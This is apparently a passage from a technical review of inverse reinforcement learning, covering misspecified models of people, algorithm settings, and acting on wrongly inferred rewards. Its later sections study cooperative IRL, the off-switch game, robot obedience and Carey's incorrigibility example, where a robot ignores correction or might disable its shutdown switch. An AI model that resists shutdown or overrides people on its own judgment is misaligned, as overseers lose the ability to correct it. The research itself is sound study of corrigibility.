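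In a test of reward inference on a 7-by-7 grid, a simulated user had mixed up the controls, so that pressing left might move the user down. Standard IRL, which assumes that the user knows the controls, failed to learn the reward. Inferring the user's beliefs about the controls first, then using them in IRL, recovered accurate rewards. Inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than doing so in two stages, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

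Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, with nine known landing sites. The players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The researchers built an assistant that used the players' inferred beliefs to work out where they expected the craft to go next, then steered it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both).

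This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the assistant never inferred a reward. The result also doesn't show that the players believed the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the true dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. For reward inference, the difference between a false belief and a simplified plan matters only if people would plan differently in the next task. The method has to keep its model of people's beliefs simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks.

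### Learning a person's habits

The Boltzmann model treats every choice as a fresh draw, so it can't represent someone who makes the same mistake every day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose that people draw a whole policy and then stick to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. In their example, a commuter takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The standard model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, while the new one predicts the longer route.

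Such a model could make a learner less overconfident. In the earlier example, a short-sighted shopper went to the near shop ten times. The learner treated the trips as ten separate pieces of evidence, so it gave the far shop's true reward of 10 a probability of about four in a billion. Suppose the learner instead assumes that the shopper chose a shop once, with the same probabilities as for a single trip, and kept going there. The ten trips then count as one piece of evidence, and the true reward has a probability of 9%. A reward of 6 is still the most likely, at 60%, but a little evidence of another kind could change that.

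Laidlaw and Dragan took the reward as known and predicted people's moves in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Because there are too many policies to list, they trained a neural network to turn random inputs into policies that were successful and varied. As a game went on, their model inferred which of these policies fitted the player's moves so far. They left reward inference to future work.

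In all three kitchens Laidlaw and Dragan tested, the standard Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other players, although it saw less than three minutes of each person's play. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour either. This claim is too general, because Skalse and Abate's guarantee holds for people who take every action sometimes and the best action most often. However, the new model is meant for people with persistent bad habits, who don't meet that condition.

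### Learning how far ahead people look

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* infers a planning depth that can change from moment to moment. It builds on adversarial IRL, which trains a policy against a classifier. The classifier learns a reward function that helps it tell people's actions from the policy's. The policy learns to earn that reward, so its actions become more like people's.

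The new method, SC-AIRL, trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. After the policies are trained, a second network, the router, learns how much weight to give each one in each situation.

The study used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Planning depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's action on maps and traffic scenarios held out from training.

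| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, same weights throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL beat standard adversarial IRL by 9.8 percentage points on the crossing task and 8.9 on the highway. A single policy with one fixed depth accounted for 6.1 and 2.5 of those points. Using several depths added 0.7 and 2.1, and letting their weights vary within an episode added the other 3.0 and 4.3. Direct imitation predicted better than any method that learned a reward, and the simple rule also did so on the highway.

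The inferred depths are also linked to personality, but the evidence is weak. People who reported more anxiety varied their depth less when crossing the road (correlation −0.30, p = 0.033). The correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for task score (p = 0.108), and their simulations showed that it could arise from differences in people's overall mix of depths. On the highway, more impulsive people increased their depth more when close to the car ahead (correlation 0.42 after controlling for score, p = 0.003), but that measure of depth barely reproduced when the researchers retrained the model (reliability 0.17 to 0.28). On the crossing task, impulsive people's depth seemed to fall more near a vehicle, but this was not significant (p = 0.080).

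### Accurate predictions, wrong rewards

SC-AIRL's better predictions don't show that it learned a better reward. It gave all depths equal weight while learning the reward and trained the router only afterwards, so any accuracy the router added can't have come from a better reward. The learned reward was also similar to that of standard adversarial IRL, with an average correlation of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Training the same method twice gave rewards that differed by almost as much. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the study can't show which method came closer. Both tasks had a scoring rule, but people may have cared about other things, such as avoiding effort.

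In simulations, where the true reward is known, the learner that best predicts a demonstrator's actions can be far worse than others at recovering the reward. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each learner predicted the demonstrators' actions after the walls were moved. The learner without a near-optimal start predicted best for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly but earned 2.6% of the possible reward, while the exact planner predicted 26% correctly and earned 98%.

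A learner can even make good decisions without learning much about the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when a person's average loss shrinks to zero, a predictor can assign all the reward to the person's last choice. This is the rational pair from the shop example. Acting on this reward means copying someone who has learned to choose well, so it loses almost nothing in the long run, but the reward is useless once the person's favourite is unavailable.

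## How do the algorithm's own settings change the reward?

The designer of an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm chooses which features the reward can depend on, how to penalise large rewards and when to stop training. These choices change the reward that the algorithm returns, even if its model of the person is perfect.

### When a feature is missing

Many IRL methods represent the reward as a weighted sum of features. Suppose both shops are worth 6, but the far shop also has a bakery, which the person values at 4, and a car park, which has no value to them because they walk. If the learner's features include the car park but not the bakery, it fits the ten trips by giving the car park a weight of 4.1. It then predicts the trips just as well as a learner whose features include the bakery.

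Then two shops open next to the person's home, one with only a bakery and one with only a car park. The learner values the first at 6 and the second at 10.1, but the person values them at 10 and 6. The learner can't discover this mistake from more trips to the old shops, because the bakery and the car park always come together there.

A missing feature can also make deliberate choices look random. If the bakery opens on half of all days and the person goes to the far shop only on those days, a learner without a feature for the bakery sees an even split between the shops and infers indifference or heavy noise. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) treats apparent noise as a possible sign of a missing feature. When a user pushes a robot to correct its path, the robot estimates how rational the push would be under the rewards it can represent, and learns less from a push that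 none of them explains.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) illustrates this with a robot that considers only its distance from the table. If the user pushes it closer to the table, it learns from the push. If the user pushes it to keep a coffee mug upright, the estimated β is low and the robot changes its reward much less. This keeps it from learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright. A low β can also result from a clumsy push, so it doesn't show that a feature is missing.

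A feature on the list can still get the wrong weight if the person overlooked it, so the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* requests extra demonstrations. In the main example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot decides whether to ask about the laptop by comparing this variation with simulated demonstrations that either optimise or ignore the distance to the laptop.

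Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The score was the true reward of the paths that the learned reward ranked highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned. These effects are small. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation but not the method's ability to detect which feature to name. The method needs a list of candidate features to start with, so it could not discover a feature missing from that list, such as the bakery.

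### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Suppose the learner's list of features now includes both the bakery and the car park. The learner can infer from the trips that their weights add up to about 4.1, but not how to divide that total between them, so the split depends on whether the regularisation favours one. A penalty on the squared weights gives each feature 2.05. A penalty on their absolute size leaves the split undetermined, because every split into two positive parts has the same total.

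The units used to record a feature also affect the recovered reward. If the programmer records the car park as "10 spaces" instead of "yes", then under the squared penalty the car park contributes 4.06 to the reward and the bakery 0.04, because a large number needs only a small weight, which adds little to the penalty.

More data removes some effects of a prior but not others. With data from ten trips, a bell-shaped prior on the far shop's value, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, lowers the estimate from 10.1 to 8.1. With 1,000 trips in the same proportions, the estimate is within 0.1 of what it would be without the prior. But no number of trips changes how the penalty divides the credit between the bakery and the car park.

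Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, choose the prior based on what the robot learned from the demonstrations. The prior keeps the robot's conclusions about well-demonstrated features, is flat for neglected ones and is concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. The robot then asks which of two paths the person prefers, choosing the pair whose answer should be most informative. The questions focus on the neglected features because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. The method's weakness is that it relies on a language model to judge which features are irrelevant. If the model judged the bakery irrelevant, the robot would start out nearly certain that the person doesn't care about it.

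In larger problems, a regulariser can control the overall form of the reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learn a Q-function and compute the reward from it. They show that each regulariser corresponds to a different measure of the mismatch between the machine's behaviour and the expert's:

- Limiting the range of the reward corresponds to total variation distance, which depends on how much the frequencies of states and actions differ.
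- Limiting how steeply the reward changes corresponds to Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far apart those states and actions are.
- Penalising the squared reward corresponds to the χ² divergence, which gives extra weight to actions that are rare for the expert.

Garg and colleagues found that all three worked well, so good performance doesn't show which kind of reward the expert had.

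Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method called LFIRL in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. The method has to fill in one unknown number per state, much like the function v in the result of Cao and colleagues. It chooses these numbers mainly by making the squared reward small. Leaving out this step made the results worse on every task tested. The choice seems to suit those tasks, but it comes from the regulariser, not the expert's behaviour.

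### What a discriminator rewards

Adversarial methods have more settings, and some of them affect the reward before the machine has learned anything. These methods train a neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the person's moves from the machine's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a move came from the person. The machine learns to increase a reward calculated from D, the discriminator trains on the machine's new moves, and the cycle repeats. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

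*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines three formulas for turning D into a reward. Suppose a one-legged robot is learning to hop, with γ = 0.9. A fall ends the episode, and the robot gets no reward afterwards. If the robot copies the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator cannot distinguish the two, so D = 0.5. In this example, D = 0.1 for a clumsy hop or a fall. The table shows the robot's total discounted reward.

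| Reward formula | Hops perfectly forever | Hops clumsily forever | Falls at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| log D | −6.9 | −23 | −2.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | −22 | −2.2 |

The first formula always rewards staying upright. The second gives more reward for falling at once than for even a perfect imitation. Under the third, which adversarial IRL (AIRL) uses, a perfect imitation earns the most reward, but a beginner still earns more by falling than by staying upright. Kostrikov and colleagues note that machines trained with AIRL commonly end episodes early for this reason.

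They then tested the first formula with a discriminator that learned nothing and always returned 0.5. Although the robot saw no demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score in Hopper, a simulated version of this task, and beat a robot trained to copy the expert's actions directly. This success came entirely from the formula.

The same formula fails when the aim is to finish quickly. In the paper's example, retold here with a shop, a person walks from home to a corner and then into the shop, which ends the episode. Suppose the machine already copies this route perfectly, so each move gives a reward of −log(0.5) = 0.69. Nobody walks from the corner back home, so assume that move gives 0. At γ = 0.9, the direct route gives 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.69 = 1.3. Returning home from the corner once before going to the shop gives 1.8, because the machine collects the reward for the first move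 twice. Perfect imitation is therefore unstable, since the machine can get more reward by taking the detour.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating "finished" as a state that continues forever and having the discriminator learn its reward too. If that state also earns 0.69 per step, the direct route is worth 6.9 and the detour 6.3. They tested the fix on simulated robot arms that had to reach or push blocks, using human demonstrations given in virtual reality. The machine failed completely with the first formula and no reward for the finished state, even when it had 600 demonstrations, but it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations with the fix.

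### Stopping time, smoothness and network size

The reward depends on when training stops. Once the machine copies the person perfectly, D is 0.5 for all their moves, so those moves all earn the same reward. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *f-IRL* that such a reward can't train a new policy from scratch. Stopping earlier gives a reward that depends on the mistakes the machine was still making.

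AIRL avoids this by including the machine's policy in the discriminator's formula. Zhou and Li (2024) explain in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward is then the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. In the original shop example, the maximum causal entropy shopper chooses the far shop 94% of the time. Setting out for it earns log 0.94 = −0.06, entering the near shop earns −2.8, and entering the far shop earns 0 because no other move is possible there. This reward reproduces the person's behaviour on the original roads. But if the roadworks add steps that also earn 0, the machine will go to the far shop however long the walk becomes. AIRL can produce a more portable reward by making it depend only on the state and using a second network to absorb potential shaping, which is a choice of reward class.

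A gradient penalty stops the discriminator's output from changing too steeply as its input changes. Without one, the discriminator can memorise a few demonstrations and give almost no reward to anything else, so behaviour close to the demonstrations earns no more than behaviour far from them. A larger network makes memorising easier, while one that is too small may be unable to detect important differences. Normalisation rescales the observations so that each varies by a similar amount. This removes the effect of arbitrary units of measurement, but it also gives trivial observations as much initial influence as important ones.

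*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to test over 50 choices, including all of those above except the stopping time. It found that demonstrations from artificial agents are a poor substitute for human ones, so settings that work well with simulated experts may work badly with people. It scored each agent by the true reward the agent earned, so its results don't show which settings recover the best reward function.

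Reports disagree about how well individual methods perform. In 2020, Ni and colleagues found the method f-MAX extremely sensitive to its settings and said AIRL performed poorly even after "tremendous tuning". They were promoting a rival method, but they cite two other papers with similar findings about AIRL. In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared nine methods on six tasks by measuring how strongly the learned reward correlated with the true one. LFIRL came first, with an average correlation of 0.77, and AIRL came fourth, with 0.66. IQ-Learn came second to last, with 0.53, although its developers had reported a high correlation in 2021.

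The tasks and implementations differed, and even within a single task an algorithm's ranking can depend on the measure used. In the smallest maze, AIRL ranks seventh of nine by the correlation between recovered and true reward values, but second by how well it orders them. Both measures are sensitive to potential shaping, so a recovered reward can score badly even when it is equivalent to the true one.

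### Tuning without the true reward

Researchers often choose all these settings by keeping whichever ones earn the most true reward, but someone who had the true reward wouldn't need IRL. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, object that earlier work used the true reward to decide when to stop training or which policy to keep.

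Using the true reward to choose the algorithm's settings can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings whose true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best setting scores about 79, while a user who can't see the true reward and picks at random can expect only 60.

Hussenot and colleagues studied this selection problem for imitation learning in 2021. The error in predicting withheld demonstrations can substitute for the true reward, but Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) show in *RACE* that it can mislead. They ranked saved versions of robot policies on eight simulated tasks, by mean squared prediction error and by actual success. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.22, so versions with lower error tended to be slightly less successful.

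RACE penalises one large error more than many small ones because a robot can recover from many small errors but not from one that breaks a cup. It treats an error as harmless if it is no larger than the usual differences between successful demonstrations in similar situations. Suppose that threshold is 0.7. Policy A makes a single error of size 2 on the second of ten steps, while policy B makes an error of 0.7 on every step. A has the lower mean squared error, 0.40 against 0.49, but B scores 1 at every step. A scores 0.16 on its bad step, and because RACE multiplies each step's score by all the earlier ones, A's running score stays at 0.16 from then on. Averaged over the ten steps, A scores 0.24 and B scores 1.

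RACE's rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with actual success. In the example with 20 settings, a substitute with that correlation would raise the user's expected score from 60 to about 76, while one with a correlation of −0.22 would lower it to 56.

Chiang and colleagues choose policies using a different substitute, which rewards the machine for reaching states from which it can return to the demonstrated path in one step. They report that this correlates well with the true reward on simulated robot tasks. But both methods select policies that behave successfully or stay close to the expert. Choosing a reward is harder, because withheld behaviour can help only if the candidate rewards predict different behaviour. The same limit applies to choosing β or the planning horizon by cross-validation. For example, withheld trips to the old shops can't show whether the reward of 4.1 belongs to the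 bakery or the car park.

One way round this is to use simulated people, whose true rewards are known. *Robots That Know What to Ask* tunes its high and low β values this way, but the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles real people. Asking the person a well-chosen question is more direct. If the learner asks them to choose between a shop with only a bakery and one with only a car park, the answer at β = 1 favours one explanation over the other by about 60 to 1.

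### Is fitting the demonstrations the right target?

Zhou and Li argue that the learner should aim for a reward that fits the task, even if another reward fits the demonstrations better. They define a task by dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one.

Suppose visiting either shop is acceptable but staying at home is not. The true reward is then aligned with the task, but the swapped reward from the earlier table, which exchanges the values of home and the near shop, is not. Zhou and Li's method keeps a set of candidate rewards under which the demonstrator does nearly as well as possible. It then trains a policy to minimise its largest regret under any of these rewards.

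If the far shop closes, a machine that considers both rewards would choose between home and the near shop with equal probability. The person would then get groceries half the time, but would never get them if the machine used only the swapped reward. Zhou and Li report that their method beat standard ones on complex tasks with few demonstrations, and when the environment changed.

The method still has a setting that determines how well the demonstrator must do under a reward for that reward to stay in the set. Zhou and Li suggest adjusting it according to the results, which requires someone to judge whether the results are acceptable. That is practical for a delivery robot, but in value alignment, what people would find acceptable is a large part of what the learner is trying to find out.

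### What a baseline comparison should report

When a new method beats an IRL baseline, the difference may come from the tuning. A reader needs four pieces of information to check:

- **The search ranges and the number of settings tried.** Each method should get the same tuning budget. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps and demonstrations, but equal training doesn't guarantee equal tuning.
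- **The number of random seeds.** Chen and colleagues used five runs and Kostrikov and colleagues used ten. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 6.3, so a gap of ten points could be chance. The final runs should use new seeds, because the best setting in a search is partly the luckiest.
- **The selection rule.** If it used the true reward, the paper should also give the score under a rule that a real user could apply.
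- **A measure of reward recovery.** A STARC distance is one option. Another is to train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, as Ni and colleagues did, which tests whether the reward works without the policy that was trained alongside it. For adversarial methods, an untrained discriminator is a useful control, because it shows how much of the score comes from the formula alone.

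## What happens when a system acts on a wrongly inferred reward?

A wrong reward does harm only if it changes what a machine does. In the earlier example, a learner that overestimated an impatient person's patience inferred a reward of 0.81 for the far shop instead of 1.5, with the near shop worth 1. This mistake does no harm on the original roads, or if a new path shortens the walk to the far shop by one step. But a robot that acts on the inferred reward and can reach both shops equally fast will go to the near shop, and its regret will be one third of the reward available.

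The inferred reward was equally wrong in all three cases. The loss is at most the error on the option the robot picks plus the error on the option it should have picked, here 0 + 0.69. A robot therefore loses reward by overvaluing the option it picks or undervaluing the better one.

### Searching more options makes errors more costly

Suppose a robot has the correct reward for a familiar shop, which is 6. It also considers unfamiliar options whose true reward is 0, but its inferred rewards for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. The chance that at least one unfamiliar option looks better than the shop is 2.3% with one option, 21% with ten and 90% with a hundred. A robot that searches a hundred options therefore usually picks a worthless one, even though each estimate is as accurate as before, because the highest of many estimates tends to be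 an overestimate.

Acting on the mean of a correct posterior avoids this problem, because the posterior already discounts estimates that look too good. This works only if the prior and the behavioural model are right.

### Rewards that have to work somewhere new

Villin and colleagues try to prevent such losses by letting the learner choose which environment the expert demonstrates in. The available environments share a reward but differ in their dynamics. The learner cycles through them for a while, then repeatedly selects the one where the next demonstration should add the most information about the reward.

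Their guarantee extends to environments the learner has never seen. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss there is at most

C / N + g · B² + ε.

N is the number of demonstrations, and C grows with the number of independent parts of the reward that the training environments can reveal. B limits the size of the reward, and g measures how strongly the best behaviour in the new environment depends on parts that no training environment reveals. ε is the largest loss from the expert's own mistakes in any training environment. More demonstrations shrink only C / N, and a better set of environments can shrink g, but neither reduces ε.

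The theorem shows where losses come from, but it can't be used to predict their size because the constants it omits can be enormous. At the settings used in the experiments, the proof holds only if the expert's mistaken reward weights differ from the true ones by at most 1/202,000. If the training environments leave gaps, the constant can exceed e^400,000.

Villin and colleagues generated random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The environments in a set either all differ from each other by similar amounts (an even set) or include some that are much more unusual than others (an uneven set). The table shows the largest loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100.

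| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. Choosing the environments helped most in the uneven sets, and the version without the initial cycle did best even though the proof requires that cycle. In a second test with 100 mazes, choosing the mazes actively needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through them did with 100. The active method often picked mazes in which walls block every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach have the same reward.

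The simulated expert always behaved as the learner assumed, so none of these numbers measures the effect of a wrong human model.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a different source of loss. The usual approach infers a reward in one environment, freezes it and plans in another, so any fitting error from the first step passes directly into the plan. The paper's coupled method solves inference and planning together in a way that cancels the main effect of this error, but errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

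The researchers tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The new environment differed in its dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The learner had 2,500 episodes of expert treatment and 25,000 episodes from the new environment. The results are averages over ten datasets, with ten training runs each. At the lowest temperature tested, coupling reduced the mean squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but reduced regret only from 0.171 to 0.168.

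A 92% improvement in the values therefore reduced regret by about 2%, probably because an error that raises the value of every action in a state equally doesn't affect the choice between them.

The two-step approach also made its largest errors on the actions that its own policy chose, with a mean squared error of 82.7, compared with 5.4 over all actions in the data. We would expect this if planning favours actions whose values are overestimated. However, the first figure weights every state equally and the second gives common states more weight, so large errors in rare states could also produce the gap. Squared errors also don't show whether the values were too high or too low.

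### Making the human a partner

In both studies, the machine stops learning once it starts to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the human involved in cooperative IRL, which they define as a game where a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows its parameters θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the human act. They prove that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, not on the whole history.

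In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore has a reason to violate standard IRL's assumption that they act as they would alone.

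In a navigation task with simulated human teachers, regret was lowest when the robot assumed that the teacher had an intermediate level of rationality. As explained earlier, neither random nor perfectly optimal behaviour reveals much about the reward.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated humans who make Boltzmann choices and must estimate what the robot believes. In one game, the human and the robot pick ingredients for a dish that only the human knows. A robot that assumed the human was perfectly rational did worst, because it ruled out every preference for which the human's action wasn't the best one.

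Li and colleagues then varied the human's β. At β = 0.5, the robot's beliefs were still oscillating after 500 steps. The human's estimate of the robot's beliefs became accurate after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. Yet the robot gave the true preference a higher probability at β = 5 than at β = 10, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is because robots learn less from nearly perfect humans. The results are averages of ten runs. The simulated human follows the same choice formula that the robot uses to interpret its actions, so the test measures the effect of human noise when the robot has the right kind of model of the human.

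### Why an uncertain robot accepts correction

A robot that could be wrong about the reward should let people stop it, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show when it has a reason to do so. The robot has a plan, such as ordering a week's food from the far shop. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The plan is worth U to the person, and being off is worth 0. If p(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting is

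Δ = E[ p(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to U being 3 and a 30% probability to U being −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 on average. Waiting is worth 2.1 if the person is perfectly rational, because they stop the plan exactly when it is bad. It is worth 1.99 if the person makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1, but only 0.47 if β = 0.05, so the robot does better by acting without asking such an erratic person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

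The robot also loses its incentive to wait if it is too confident that its plan is good. At β = 1, waiting is worthwhile only while the robot assigns at least a 2.8% probability to the plan being bad. If a wrong inference lowers that probability from 30% to 2%, the robot acts without waiting. Overestimating β during learning can cause this overconfidence.

When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

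Δ = σ² · E[ p′(U) ] − |μ| · P(correction).

The slope p′(U) measures how closely the person's decision tracks the plan's value. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections were as unrelated to the plan's value as power cuts. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is more uncertain or the person is more discerning.

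In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from. In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more from that source and then decide for itself.

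### When should a robot follow orders?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from shutdown to orders in general. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot can take that action or a different one. If the robot's model is right, acting on its posterior mean for the reward earns at least as much on average as always obeying, and more if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only good orders.

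Whether a wrong β changes the robot's actions depends on how the robot estimates the reward. If it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the wrong β only rescales the reward, so its actions stay the same. If it uses the posterior mean, its actions can change, because the prior doesn't rescale with the likelihood. Milli and colleagues therefore prefer the simpler maximum-likelihood estimate. However, no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists after a single order, so they also propose a limit on the size of the reward. As noted earlier, such a limit can stop the learner from compensating for a wrong β.

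Missing features do more damage. Suppose three bakeries lie at different distances along a road, and distance is the only feature in the robot's model. The robot will prefer the farthest bakery if its estimated weight on distance is positive, and the nearest if it is negative. If the person orders from the middle bakery because its bread is better, the robot will never go there unless the estimated weight is exactly zero.

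In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots missing some of those features disobeyed too often and sometimes earned less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually outperformed the always-obedient robot by as much as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

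In one proposed test for missing features, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether a reward fitted to each order alone would recommend the same action. With the right features, nearly every order should pass. If too many fail, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

The test detects only orders that the robot's features can't explain. In the earlier example where the far shop has both a bakery and a car park, a robot whose model includes only the car park can explain every order to go there, so it passes the test even though its reward is wrong.

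### Errors outside the robot's uncertainty

The theorems about deference assume that the robot's uncertainty covers the truth. *Human Control* (2023) makes the requirements explicit. It proves that a cooperative IRL agent shuts down whenever an attentive human would ask it to, provided that four conditions hold:

- The agent knows the human's values.
- It is able to bring about its own shutdown.
- The human never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed.
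- The agent knows everything that the human has observed.

An agent with a wrongly inferred reward fails the first condition.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when a system acts on a wrongly inferred reward. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54 when θ = 1.

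The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the human. But it now rates the risky action as better for both values of θ, so no order to stop can change its choice. In 5% of cases θ = 1, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is at most −0.6 and the human would be better off without the robot.

A hard-wired off switch helps. The human can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys, which yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. However, this works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the switch operates. Carey considers two ways of removing the incentive to avoid it:

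- A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off, so it is useless.
- A payment equal to whatever the robot expected to earn by continuing works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, but fails if it brings even a tiny benefit.

The ten-order test can also fail if the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but then carries out the bad one.

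Carey's constructed cases show that a robot can be uncertain about the reward and still ignore correction, if its uncertainty doesn't cover the actual mistake. They don't show how often real errors take this form. Carey's preferred remedy is a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even when the prior, the reward or the list of actions is wrong. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove the module.

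*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot should treat a shutdown command as evidence about the reward. If the robot's model is right, using its own judgement works better than obeying. An override is valuable because the model may be wrong, but it has a drawback when the person at the switch is, for example, a toddler.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

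A machine can also allow for errors in the inferred reward when it plans. It can keep every plausible reward and choose an action that is acceptable under all of them, rather than acting on a single reward or their average.

The robot in the earlier example reaches both shops equally fast. Two explanations fit the person's trips equally well: either the person is patient and the far shop is worth 0.81 to them, or they are impatient and it is worth 1.5. The near shop is worth 1 in both cases. In this example, the robot gives the patient explanation a probability of 70%.

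| Rule | Near shop | Far shop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 1 | 1.02 | Far |
| Highest worst-case reward | 1 | 0.81 | Near |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.5 | 0.19 | Far |

If the impatient explanation is true, the rule based on worst-case reward picks the wrong shop, and the other two pick the right one. That rule's choice can also change when a constant is added to the rewards under one explanation, and behaviour doesn't reveal that constant. Subtracting 10 from both shops' rewards under the impatient explanation changes no preference, but the worst cases become −9 for the near shop and −8.5 for the far one, so the rule now chooses the far shop. Worst-case regret isn't affected by such shifts, but it does depend on the scale of the rewards, which a learner doesn't know if it doesn't know β. If the rewards under the patient explanation were ten times larger, the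 far shop's worst-case regret would be 1.9 and the rule would choose the near shop.

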